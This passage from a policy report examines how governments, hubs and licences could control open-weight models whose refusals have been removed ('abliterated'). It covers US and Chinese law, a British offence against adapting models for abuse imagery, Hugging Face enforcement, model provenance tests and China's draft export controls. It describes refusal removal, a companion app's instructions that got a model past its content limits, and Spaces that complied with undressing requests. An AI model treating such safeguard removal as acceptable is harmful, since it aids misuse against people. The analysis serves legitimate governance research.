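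| SB 53, frontier model | 10²⁶ | 2.4 million |

Neither of SB 1047's options would have imposed a duty on the hobbyist. The bill's supporters thought the duty should fall on the original developer because only the developer could make the model harder to misuse before release. This argument is strong when the model is closed, because the developer can keep acting on what it learns, but it fits open models less well. The developer of an open model who took the duty seriously might decide that reasonable care required keeping the weights private.

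Opponents saw that danger. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in 2024 that developers could not predict every use of their models and that the bill would discourage them from sharing their work. The final wording partly met this objection by requiring reasonable care rather than a guarantee. A university or small company that released a cheaper model would also have had no duties under the bill. But nobody knew what reasonable care meant when anyone could undo the safeguards, and a court would have had to decide.

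Newsom gave a different reason for his veto. He said the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. This is a fair criticism of every threshold in the table, but it did not lead to a law on smaller models. SB 53 kept the 10²⁶ threshold and dropped the duties on derivatives. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, describes SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*.

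### China regulates services

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They have no compute threshold and apply to any organisation or individual that uses generative AI to offer content such as text, images or video to the public in mainland China. Organisations that develop or use the technology without offering such a service to the Chinese public are exempt.

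A Chinese modifier's obligations therefore depend on what he does with the model. If he fine-tunes Qwen and runs it as a public chatbot, he is a service provider and must prevent unlawful output, including content that the authorities regard as subversive. If the service could influence public opinion, he must also get a security assessment and file details with the regulator. These duties are the same whether he used 100 million tokens or 5 trillion. The Measures do not apply if he fine-tunes the model for his own research.

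Uploading the weights for others to download falls somewhere between these cases. A regulator could call this a service to the public, but the Measures are written for someone who operates the model and can stop it producing unlawful content, which a person who has only posted a file cannot do. The Chinese authorities have even less reach over a person in Poland who posts an altered Chinese model on an American site, although they can order technical measures against foreign services that reach users in China.

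For services it covers, the Chinese approach has an advantage over counting compute. In a February 2024 technical document, China's cybersecurity standards committee told providers to test whether a model refuses at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it ought to refuse. A company that accidentally weakened a model's refusals while fine-tuning it for customer service should discover this before launch. The committee also told companies that build on someone else's model to choose one already filed with the authorities. But many of the required refusals concern politics, and a high score on those is poor evidence of how the model handles a request about nerve agents.

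One Chinese rule applies to people who modify models, whether or not they run a service. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content, and the regulation forbids any organisation or individual to remove those labels maliciously or supply tools for doing so. Someone who published a model altered specifically to strip the labels could well be breaking the rule. Few models with safeguards removed are made for that purpose, but the rule shows that Chinese regulators are willing to write rules for the general public.

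Ordinary criminal law can also apply. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted two people behind Alien Chat, a paid companion app, of producing obscene material for profit. They had reportedly written instructions that got the underlying model past its restrictions on sexual content. Both appealed. The app relied on those instructions rather than altered weights, and the prosecution concerned the content and the profit, so a case against someone who uploaded an altered model for free would be much weaker.

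China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, published by the standards committee and a national cybersecurity centre in September 2025, gives more attention to open-weight models than the Interim Measures do. It treats the spread of a base model's flaws to models built from it as a separate risk, and discusses misuse connected with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Its advice covers development, deployment and use, so some of it could be relevant to someone who modifies a model. The framework is only guidance, so ignoring it currently breaks no law and carries no penalty, though it may influence future standards.

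### Britain's offence aimed at modifiers

Britain has taken a different approach for one narrow purpose. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* will make it an offence to "make or adapt a thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The Act received royal assent in April 2026, but the official text of 25 August 2026 still marked this offence as not in force.

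The government wanted the new offence because the existing law covered the images but not the models. Its factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* (2026), says that offenders take ordinary image generators and train them on abuse images or on the likeness of a particular child. Some sell the results to other offenders. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material, found one web page linking to altered models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

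The wording suits modified models well. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information and a service, so it should cover both a full set of altered weights and a small adapter that works only when attached to somebody else's model. There is no minimum size or cost. The word "adapt" covers a person who started from a lawful release, and the ban on supply covers redistributors who changed nothing.

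The Act also gives a defence to people charged with possession or supply if they can prove that they neither knew nor had reason to suspect what the thing was. A redistributor who converts thousands of models might rely on this, unless a file name revealed a model's purpose. The person who made or adapted the model cannot use this defence. Separate defences protect the police, the intelligence agencies and the online regulator Ofcom, and internet services have a conditional exemption for material they host unknowingly.

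The offence in England and Wales covers acts abroad by British nationals and British companies, so a British citizen who made the model in Spain would still be covered. A Spanish citizen who did the same would be outside this part of the law, though anyone in Britain who downloaded the model could be guilty of possession.

The government says the offence will not criminalise AI developers. The requirement that someone made or adapted a tool for use in creating abuse images is what mainly protects them. A company that trains a general image generator does not make it for that use, even if somebody could misuse it. The hard cases are general-purpose image models with all their restrictions removed. Their makers can say they meant them for adult art, and prosecutors would have to show that the adaptation was for creating abuse images. An advertisement or a folder of training images could be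 enough to establish the purpose.

The British approach is difficult to copy for weapons or hacking. When someone fine-tunes a model on abuse images, the training data is evidence of the purpose, and only a few investigative and testing bodies have a lawful reason to do it. Removing a language model's refusals usually leaves no comparable evidence, so a law against adapting models "for use in making nerve agents" would catch a chemist who trains a model on synthesis routes but miss most of the people who remove safeguards from models.

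The British Parliament has nevertheless applied the method to a second kind of tool. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* describes an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying generators of fake intimate images, often called nudification tools. In October, the Home Office published police guidance on the offence, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026). Both offences concern tools with a narrow purpose that most people find repugnant, so Parliament did not have to decide which general refusals a model should keep.

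### Who has signed the pledges

The broadest company pledge is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Samsung, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.AI. Four more joined later, including Nvidia and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI. Each company promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

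The commitments do not mention hobbyists, but they are relevant to what a signatory releases. Under the commitments, a company's assessment should consider how well its safeguards work against foreseeable misuse. It is foreseeable that people will remove refusals from an open-weight model, so a signatory should assess what the model can do without refusals before releasing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The company still sets its own thresholds, and the commitments have no penalty for setting them too high.

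Neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek was among these 20 companies. That is a large omission, since people who modify models now choose Alibaba's Qwen far more often than any other parent model. Both companies signed a Chinese industry association's safety commitments in December 2024, which cover topics such as testing, data security and transparency. Those commitments also concern the signatories' own work. A person who downloads a model is not a party to either document.

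A company can sign a pledge and also modify another company's model. Nvidia has published models it made by further training Meta's Llama, and its Seoul commitments apply to its own frontier models however it made them. This is the only clear way a current pledge covers modification, and it applies only if the modifier is a large company that chose to sign.

The White House accord of September 2026 binds fewer companies. All six signatories except Anthropic have published open-weight models, but the accord's measures concern how a company runs itself. An outside auditor could usefully ask Meta, one of the six, what happens when someone removes a model's refusals, and Meta could delay a release because of the answer. But the auditor has no business relationship with the person who would remove them. Even Meta would face no legal penalty under the accord for releasing the model anyway.

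Only the two governments are parties to the US-China dialogue. Their proposed mechanism for reporting serious AI incidents, which VOA described as not yet operational in mid-November 2026, would not prohibit anyone from altering a model. It could still affect modifiers indirectly, because a notice about a dangerous upload would make it harder for either government to claim ignorance.

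## Can hosting sites and licences stop a modified model from spreading?

A government that learns of a dangerous upload can pursue the person who posted it or approach the site that hosts it, and the site is much easier to find. More than a thousand accounts have published models with their safeguards removed, but a few companies host most of these models, and each has a registered office, lawyers and a business to protect. Three redistributors supply about half of the compressed copies on Hugging Face, so Hugging Face could remove thousands of files by closing their accounts.

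Model hubs have less power than Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, suggests when it compares them to app stores and calls them gatekeepers. A phone maker can often prevent people from installing programs from outside its store, but a laptop will run a model file from any source.

### What the main sites forbid

Hugging Face bans sexual content that involves minors or was made without the consent of the people shown. Uploaders must also take "appropriate steps" to reduce the risk that others will use their files to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an archived copy with commentary. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* reproduces a further clause, which bans content that attempts to generate malicious code.

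None of these clauses mentions removing a model's refusals. The ban on malicious code could cover a model that writes malware on request after its refusals are removed, but that reading would also cover many unmodified models. In practice, Hugging Face tolerates models with their refusals removed and lists thousands of them under the label "abliterated".

Under its *Terms of Service* (2022), Hugging Face can remove content at its sole discretion and close an account with or without cause. In 2022 the company disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model fine-tuned on posts from an abusive internet forum, after people had downloaded it more than a thousand times.

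GitHub matters mainly because it hosts the automated software that many modifiers use to remove refusals. GitHub told the *Financial Times*, in the article that The Irish Times republished, that it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks but allows source code that someone could use to develop malware, because it has educational value. That policy clearly allows a tool for altering models.

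Ollama may have more influence over casual users than either site. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* found that 43 per cent of the applications built on safety-removed models mention Ollama in their instructions, while 14 per cent refer to direct downloads from Hugging Face. Ollama offers models from the uncensored Dolphin family by default, so it evidently does not object to such models in principle. If it dropped them, new users would have to find them elsewhere, but they could still run them in Ollama, because the program can load model files from other sites.

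ModelScope belongs to Alibaba and operates under Chinese law, which requires online platforms to verify users' identities and remove prohibited information. China has blocked Hugging Face since 2023, which makes ModelScope more important there. The Chinese government could order ModelScope to delete a model much more easily than the US government could order Hugging Face to do so. It is less clear how strictly ModelScope polices altered weights, and the Chinese authorities may care more about a model's political answers than about whether it refuses to help with weapons.

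| Site | Owner | Position on safety-removed models | Governments with the most direct authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face, Inc. | Tolerates them, subject to bans on abuse images and malicious code | United States; France and the EU through its Paris company |
| GitHub | Microsoft | Allows the tools that make them | United States |
| Ollama | Ollama | Offers some by default | United States |
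| ModelScope | Alibaba | Unclear | China |

Other governments can still regulate the service that a foreign site offers to their residents.

### The rules Hugging Face already has

The effect of a ban on models with their safeguards removed would depend on enforcement, and Hugging Face has a poor record of enforcing its existing bans. Besides hosting files, the company runs models for visitors through Spaces, small web applications that users create. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, tested the models behind nine leading image-editing Spaces with a simple request to undress an AI-generated person, and seven complied.

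They also had a language model read the code of popular image and video Spaces. Only 3 per cent checked the output for forbidden images, and none checked users' requests. This method could miss a filter outside the code, but the nine tests suggest that few such filters were working.

Bouchaud and Semenzin published their own Spaces, which recorded requests and returned an error message, to see what people wanted. Of 1,081 requests in a week, 73 per cent were sexual, and about 50 of those concerned a minor. The sample covers only free image editors, so it doesn't show how people use language models. But Hugging Face was failing to prevent something its own policy forbids, on computers it controls.

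Hugging Face has reportedly said that it could not filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. In July 2026, Senator Maggie Hassan of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) asked the company whether it had ever tried. A week later, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically tested Spaces and found some that could produce such images, according to an update to its *Unmoderated by Design* (2026). This makes the company's claim less convincing, although finding a Space that can produce such images is easier than checking every image.

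Language models with their safeguards removed are even easier to find, because their makers advertise them. If Hugging Face started deleting everything labelled "abliterated", uploaders would soon stop using the word. The company would then have to send each suspicious model a set of harmful requests and see how often it refused. This would cost money but be technically simple. Even if the tests missed some models, their makers could no longer advertise them openly, and fewer casual users would find them.

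### When a hub is liable for its users' files

The EU's Digital Services Act protects a hosting company from liability for a user's illegal file if the company does not know about the file and removes it promptly after learning of it. Anyone can notify the company, and a sufficiently precise notice can establish that the company knows. Governments may not require a host to monitor everything its users upload.

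The Act leaves the definition of illegal content to other laws, usually national and occasionally EU, as Virkkunen (2026), an executive vice-president of the European Commission, told a member of the European Parliament. If neither Polish nor EU law forbids the hobbyist's altered version of the hypothetical Heron model, a notice about it does not oblige Hugging Face to do anything. If the company removes her version anyway, it must give her a clear and specific explanation, as the European Commission points out.

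In June 2026 the EU's Court of Justice made this protection less secure for sites that rank content. According to Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance*, the court held that a site may lose its protection by controlling how content reaches users, even if it doesn't know a particular item is illegal. Hugging Face orders models and Spaces by popularity and relevance, so the ruling could affect it. But the case concerned an older law, and the Digital Services Act assumes that a platform can rank content and remain protected. The ruling also doesn't affect lawful files.

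From 2 December 2026, the EU will prohibit certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A notice about a Space that generates such material should then have clear legal force. Model weights alone are harder to classify as an AI system, because they do nothing until someone loads them into a program.

Without waiting for the new ban, the French high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred Hugging Face to the Commission, the French media regulator and the police service that takes reports of illegal content (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that the Commission was examining the findings. Hugging Face (2023) describes itself as based in the United States and France,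 so the French authorities have a local company to deal with.

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects hosting sites more strongly. Courts may not treat a site as the publisher of information that someone else provided, and this normally holds even after the site has been told about the material. A separate provision protects sites that remove objectionable material in good faith. Hugging Face could therefore keep or delete every model whose safeguards have been removed, with little risk of losing a lawsuit either way.

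Section 230 does not block federal criminal charges or copyright claims. It may also give less protection when a hub runs a model itself. The output of a Space comes partly from the company's own computers, so a court might decide that the company helped create it.

Congress could pass a law requiring hubs to remove certain models. The law would probably face a constitutional challenge, because a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Publishers of model weights would argue for similar protection, although weights are not source code.

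### What Australia achieved

Australia has rules specifically for "model distribution platforms". These platforms must respond to reports, act on models that they know people have used to make child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, and require uploaders to reduce the risk of misuse. After eSafety raised concerns, Hugging Face changed its terms for all account holders, not only Australians. It must now enforce those terms or risk penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

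This is the best evidence that a government can influence a hub based abroad. But the AI Forensics researchers found the failures in Spaces after Hugging Face had agreed to the new wording, so a change of terms may achieve little by itself.

GitHub resisted, arguing in May 2025 that it was not a model distribution platform, according to letters that eSafety (2026) released. It blocks ordinary files larger than 100 mebibytes, and its service for large files limits each one to between 2 and 5 gibibytes. Heron's 15-gigabyte compressed copy would have to be split into more than 140 ordinary files, or at least three large ones.

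The regulator replied that distributing models need only be one of the site's purposes, that users could upload a model in several pieces, and that the rules also covered supporting code. GitHub still disagreed and argued that it could not detect how people used a model it did not run.

GitHub is right that a host cannot see what happens to a file after it is downloaded, so a law for hubs can sensibly require checks on what they distribute but not reports on what users do with it. Australia also requires platforms to enforce policies against using the service for a wider range of material, including some about crime, violence and drugs. But its rules on what a model could generate cover only child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material, so they do not require a hub to remove a model that helps with fraud or hacking.

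### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Nvidia confirmed in September 2026 that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Hugging Face remains independent until the purchase closes, which Nvidia expects in the first half of 2027. US Justice Department officials have asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*.

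The same laws would apply to the hub after the purchase, but its owner would be Nvidia, which has more dealings with governments than Hugging Face does. The US government controls which chips Nvidia may export, so an official who wanted a model removed could pressure the company without a new law. Nvidia could also easily afford more moderators.

Nvidia has commercial reasons not to restrict models. It sells the chips people use to run and modify them, publishes open-weight models itself, and has lobbied against restrictions on them. Nvidia says the hub will stay open to the entire AI industry. The Next Web (2026) points out that much of Hugging Face's value comes from its independence from the companies that use it. If developers came to distrust the new owner, some would move their models to other sites, and a rule covering Hugging Face would apply to fewer models.

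### One account and 936 copies

One redistributor published 936 compressed copies of safety-removed models, 11 per cent of all such copies in the 10a Labs census. The account and its files have disappeared from Hugging Face since the researchers collected their data. The researchers give no reason, so either the company or the owner may have removed them.

Only 74 per cent of the account's models had names or descriptions that suggested missing safeguards, so about 330 others disappeared with them. This is a drawback of acting against accounts instead of files, and it would be far greater for the redistributor that converts models in bulk, because few of its models have had their safeguards removed.

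Copies very likely persist elsewhere, as 10a Labs states. People who had downloaded the files still have them, and other redistributors had often compressed the same originals. The originals were in other people's accounts, so anyone could make a new compressed copy. Hugging Face's terms contain nothing to prevent this. When the company closes an account, other users' copies stay in place, and anyone who publishes a model there gives every other user an irrevocable licence to reproduce it through the site.

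But 10a Labs did not count the surviving copies. The average of 2.4 copies per original overstates how well backed up many models are, because one producer's 192 originals account for about 1,800 of the copies. The remaining originals average 1.9 copies, and some must have fewer. For some models, the only version that ran easily on a laptop may have been on the missing account.

The researchers also did not measure whether people used these models less. Hugging Face could find out from its download records by comparing the originals that this account had repackaged with similar ones that the account hadn't, before and after the removal. If the surviving copies gained as many downloads as the deleted ones used to get, users had switched. A smaller rise would suggest that some had given up.

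Removing a modified model from a hosting site probably deters some people. Applications built on models with their safeguards removed multiplied when installation became easier, not when the number of such models jumped, so inconvenience seems to matter. A teenager following a tutorial may give up when the link no longer works. Someone planning a crime has a stronger reason to keep looking, and needs to find only one copy.

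### Where removed models go

In May 2025 payment companies pressed Civitai, a site for sharing image models, into banning models that reproduced the likenesses of real people. Users quickly organised on the chat service Discord, downloaded the models and posted them on Hugging Face, where 404 Media found more than 5,000 (*Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*). Civitai had announced the ban in advance and given uploaders a short period before deletion, which also gave everyone else time to make copies.

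The Civitai models moved to a larger and more respectable site. A joint rule for the main hubs would have prevented that. The hubs could share a list of banned files, as large platforms already do with known abuse images. But a simple list would match only exact copies, and recompressing a model at a different precision produces different files.

If all the large hubs refused a model, people could still share it directly. In March 2023 someone leaked Meta's first Llama model through BitTorrent, a system in which users download pieces of a file from one another and no central company can receive a notice. Mistral published one of its own models the same way later that year. The creator of the automated removal tool told NPR, in the interview carried by WXXI News, that he is already working to keep it available if hubs take down abliterated models.

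Direct sharing has drawbacks for users. It offers no reliable search or download counts, and a file from a stranger may contain malware or a worse model than its name suggests. A new website could solve some of these problems, but it would have to pay for the traffic. If the 13 million downloads that the tool's author claims averaged 5 gigabytes each, they would total 65 million gigabytes, which would cost $650,000 at one cent per gigabyte. Hugging Face provides this service to modifiers for free, so they would be worse off without it.

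### What licences forbid

A developer can also try to control modification through the licence on the original weights. Meta and Google have used licences that forbid certain uses, while most current Qwen and DeepSeek models have standard software licences without such restrictions.

| Licence | Typical models | Forbidden uses | Removal of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama community licence | Meta's Llama | Many, including military use, weapons and crime | Forbidden in the policy for Llama 3.2 and later |
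| Gemma terms | Google's Gemma 3 | Many, including dangerous and illegal activity | Forbids attempts to get round safety filters |
| Apache 2.0 | Most recent Qwen models, OpenAI's gpt-oss | None | Allowed |
| MIT | DeepSeek's R1 and later main models | None | Allowed |

Anyone who republishes an altered version of a model released under the Apache licence must include the licence and state that the files have changed. The MIT licence only requires including the copyright notice and the licence text. Neither licence prohibits removing a model's refusals, though criminal law still applies to what people do with the result. DeepSeek's earlier licence for its V3 model banned military use, but the company switched to MIT terms in 2025.

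As Meta's policy is worded, everyone who has published an abliterated Llama 3.3 has broken the licence. Meta can end their licence and demand that they delete the model. But it has to find them first, and then decide whether suing a hobbyist is worth the cost and bad publicity.

Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) examined ten leading developers. All ten had published restrictions on the use of their models, but only three disclosed how they enforced them. A company with a closed model can at least suspend a customer who breaks its rules, whereas Meta cannot see what people do with Llama on their own computers.

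A rights holder can send Hugging Face a copyright takedown notice, which is quicker than suing. If the uploader formally objects, the files may return unless the rights holder begins legal action within 14 working days, according to ConductAtlas. After the Llama weights leaked in 2023, Meta used a similar procedure to have GitHub take down a program that downloaded them, but the weights continued to circulate through BitTorrent.

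Licence enforcement depends partly on whether copyright covers model weights, which is legally unsettled. Copyright protects human creative work, and weights are numbers that a computer calculated during training. If courts decide that copyright does not cover weights, a licence is only a contract, which is much harder to enforce against someone who got the files from a redistributor and never agreed to it.

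Even a perfectly enforceable Llama licence would cover a shrinking share of modified models, because the people who make them now choose Qwen far more often. A government that asked developers to adopt stricter licences would be asking Alibaba to give up terms that have helped make Qwen popular.

### ChatBIT

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had built a military chatbot, ChatBIT, on an early Llama model with 13 billion weights. Some of them worked at the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of China's armed forces. The researchers had fine-tuned the model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue so that it could gather intelligence and help with operational decisions. They claimed it outperformed some other models that were roughly 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they had measured this. It is not known whether the armed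 forces ever used it.

Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company said any use of its models by the Chinese armed forces was unauthorised. It does not appear to have taken the researchers to court. Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it would let US defence agencies and their contractors use Llama, but the ban still applied to some other armed forces.

A lawsuit by Meta would have achieved little. The Llama licence requires disputes to be heard in California courts, where a Chinese military institute could claim immunity as part of a foreign state. If Meta won, it would need a Chinese court to enforce the judgment against China's armed forces. If the court ordered the institute to delete the model, compliance would be impossible to check on a military network.

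Licences are almost useless against an army, but they have more effect on companies that do business in the developer's country. An American firm that built a weapons product on Llama without permission could lose customers and investors, and the developer might win a lawsuit against it. The licence also gives the developer a clear basis for condemning misuse and asking a hub to remove a copy.

The same researchers could now start from Qwen or DeepSeek's R1 without breaking any licence. ChatBIT also differs from a hobbyist's upload because the academy is part of the Chinese state. If China had pledged not to build such a model, ChatBIT would count as the government's own conduct, and another country could complain that China had broken its pledge without relying on Meta's licence.

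### Tracing a model to its parent

Enforcing a licence, or a hub's ban on derivatives of a particular model, requires knowing which model an upload came from. The simplest way to find out is to read the upload's description, but uploaders often don't name the parent model. 10a Labs could not identify the origin of 6.3 per cent of the safety-removed models in its collection, even though the makers of such models tend to advertise what they have done. Most of these were compressed copies of models with invented names.

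The weights themselves are better evidence of a model's origin. Developers begin training from random numbers, so two models trained separately have unrelated weights. Fine-tuning and abliteration change the weights only slightly, so a modified model still closely resembles its parent. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair, though 21 models are a small sample of what people upload. Someone modifying a model can disguise the resemblance by rearranging the weights without changing what the model does, so the researchers devised a second test designed to withstand this.

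Sometimes an investigator can only send questions to a model, for example when a company runs it behind a chatbot. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a method for this that checks whether a suspect model gives the same answers as the supposed parent more often than unrelated models do. In tests on more than 600 models, 90 to 95 per cent of the matches it reported were correct, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the true derivatives.

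Those figures would be worse in a search of a large hub, where a smaller share of models descend from the parent. Suppose a test detects 85 per cent of derivatives and wrongly flags 1 per cent of unrelated models. If 1,000 of 2,000 models descend from the parent, the test flags 850 correctly and 10 wrongly. If only 20 do, it flags 17 correctly and about 20 wrongly, so more than half of the models it flags are unrelated. A hub could use such a test to choose models for closer inspection, but it should not delete files on the result alone.

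Even a successful match could show only that the file on the Indonesian user's laptop descends from Heron, not that a hobbyist in Poland removed the refusals. To identify the hobbyist, investigators would need account records from the hub, and Hugging Face asks new users for little more than an email address and a name.

These methods don't work on a model that its maker keeps private, because there is nothing to compare and nobody to question. Reuters learned of ChatBIT because the researchers had described it in a published paper and named Llama as its base. If they hadn't, Meta would probably never have known about it.

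## Can governments act before the weights are released?

Hosting rules and licence terms take effect only after a developer has published a model. A government can also act earlier, while the only copies of the weights are on the developer's machines. A release-stage control is a rule that applies to the original developer at that point. It might require the developer to test the model, notify the authorities, remove a dangerous ability, obtain a licence or keep the weights private.

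A rule that applies before release has to reach far fewer people than one aimed at modifiers. Alibaba and Meta developed the parent models of 80 per cent of the new derivatives that Lambert and Brand counted in February 2026. A government that wants to influence which models modifiers work with next year could deal with a handful of companies instead of more than a thousand accounts with online handles.

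### Future models and existing ones

Suppose China had introduced a strict release rule the day after the hypothetical Heron model came out. The rule would cover Heron's successor, but the Polish hobbyist could still alter the first Heron and the Indonesian user could still run it. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine one that refuses. But the developer of an open-weight model can only stop distributing its own copy.

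A release rule slows the growth in what people can do with modified models, but does not reduce what they can do already. Holding back one release might prevent a great deal of harm if next year's models could give competent help with a weapon and this year's cannot, but it would come too late if a public model already gives that help.

Older models also become more useful after release. Programs such as ARTEX let a model carry out attacks without any change to its weights, and modifiers can train an old model on the answers of a newer one. The benefit of holding back a model would probably shrink over time, but a delay of a year or two could still let defenders prepare.

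A government would also have to make developers protect their unreleased weights. Meta had given its first Llama model only to approved researchers when someone leaked it, and a rule about publication would not have prevented the leak.

### China's draft export catalogue

China's government keeps a catalogue of technologies whose export it bans or restricts. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the July 2025 edition. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. According to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), the draft would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence to export the other 17.

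One of the licensing entries covers the core technology of large models, including the weights, important checkpoints (copies saved partway through training), source code and architecture design. The entry applies to any model that meets at least one of three tests.

| Test | Threshold | Chinese models that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | 10²⁶ operations | None released by 20 October 2026 |
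| Size | 2 trillion parameters | Four, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max |
| Ranking | World top ten in a public evaluation | Depends on which rankings count |

The model counts come from ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), which relied on estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI.

Accounts disagree about how the tests combine. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, described the size and ranking tests as applying to models trained on "important data", a legal category for information whose leak could endanger national security or public safety. According to three closer readings, by ChinaTalk, Jincheng Tongda & Neal and National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026), a model needs to meet only one test to be covered. In the two law-focused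 readings, important data is also a separate entry.

The lawyers' version is more likely to be right. Under it, a model with 2 trillion parameters would need a licence even if its training data contained nothing sensitive. A much smaller model trained on important data would usually need one too, though Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe exceptions. One covers models for which such data makes up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training data, provided the developer takes certain precautions. No company could export a model trained on "core data", the most sensitive category.

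### Why the draft counts size as well as computing power

The largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the compute threshold. Chinese developers are short of advanced chips, so many build mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each fragment of text. The name of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B indicates that it has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active at a time.

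The usual approximation, operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens, counts only the active parameters in a model of this kind. Alibaba would have to train its 2.4-trillion-parameter model on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. If all the parameters were active, about 7 trillion tokens would be enough. A compute threshold alone would therefore miss very large Chinese models, as ChinaTalk points out, although a developer could avoid the size threshold by keeping its model just under 2 trillion parameters. Doing so would conflict with the plans Alibaba announced in September for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

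The ranking test is the hardest to predict. A model would qualify if it was among the world's top ten at the time of export on overall performance, specialised ability, volume of use, safety, training efficiency or some other measure. Because safety is one of the measures, a developer could bring its model under the rule by making it one of the ten safest. The draft does not name a ranking body, and rankings often disagree. Heron has 30 billion parameters, one sixty-seventh of the size threshold, but it could still need a licence if enough people used it.

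Apart from the ranking test, the thresholds are better suited to controlling the most advanced Chinese technology than to controlling people who modify models. A model with 2 trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes even at 4 bits per parameter, so hardly anyone could run it at home. Most of the smaller models that hobbyists usually alter could still be exported freely.

ChinaTalk places the large-model entry among those that mainly protect Chinese intellectual property. The ministry gives security as a reason for the AI controls, and says that some of the technologies could help non-state actors attack critical infrastructure. Both motives are plausible. Other entries in the draft are aimed more directly at hacking, and would ban the export of certain AI technology for generating malicious code and require a licence for some tools that find software vulnerabilities.

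### Whether the draft would stop an open release

According to China's Ministry of Commerce, its proposed export controls would not let it act before release on most models that meet a threshold. Its published explanation, reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), excludes technology that is already public through an open release or an academic paper and promises automatic licences for open-source exports.

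A company publishing a large model for the first time would need the automatic licence because, as the National Law Review notes, the model is not already public. The exclusion would apply once the weights were public.

Suppose Heron's developer trains a successor, Heron 2, with 2.5 trillion parameters and no sensitive data. The draft and the ministry's explanation suggest the following treatment.

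| Activity | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| The company sells access abroad through an API or app | No export licence |
| The company runs Heron 2 on its own cloud servers abroad | Licence, possibly automatic |
| The company delivers the weights to a German customer | Licence |
| The company publishes the weights for the first time | Automatic licence |
| The company goes on distributing the first Heron | No licence, because the model is already public |
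| A hobbyist in Poland alters a published copy of Heron 2 | No licence, because no technology leaves China |

A modifier living in China is a less certain case. If he fine-tuned Heron 2 and posted the result on a foreign site, his altered weights would be new, even though the original weights were public. He would probably qualify for an automatic licence, if the authorities thought the rule applied to him at all.

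The ministry says open-source exports could basically proceed as soon as the company files its application. It has not yet explained who would qualify or whether officials could refuse. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, told the South China Morning Post that it was unclear what this promise would mean in practice (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). Even if officials always granted the licence, they would have advance notice of a release and could use that time to ask the company to wait.

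*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that the Chinese government can already stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, by legal or other means, and that it had evidently not considered earlier releases such as Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Open models win Chinese companies users, investors and influence abroad. They also let a company with too few chips spread its technology without running every user's requests itself.

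Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change Beijing's mind, because the authorities already monitor online communication closely and the best models need expensive hardware. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is more likely to do so. The draft's entries on hacking, published two months later, fit that prediction fairly well.

### Registration, and the wait for a final rule

One part of the October announcement took effect immediately. Until the final catalogue is in force, companies must register exports of the listed technologies beforehand, including exports already under way. They register by filing a form, without seeking approval. The form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases.

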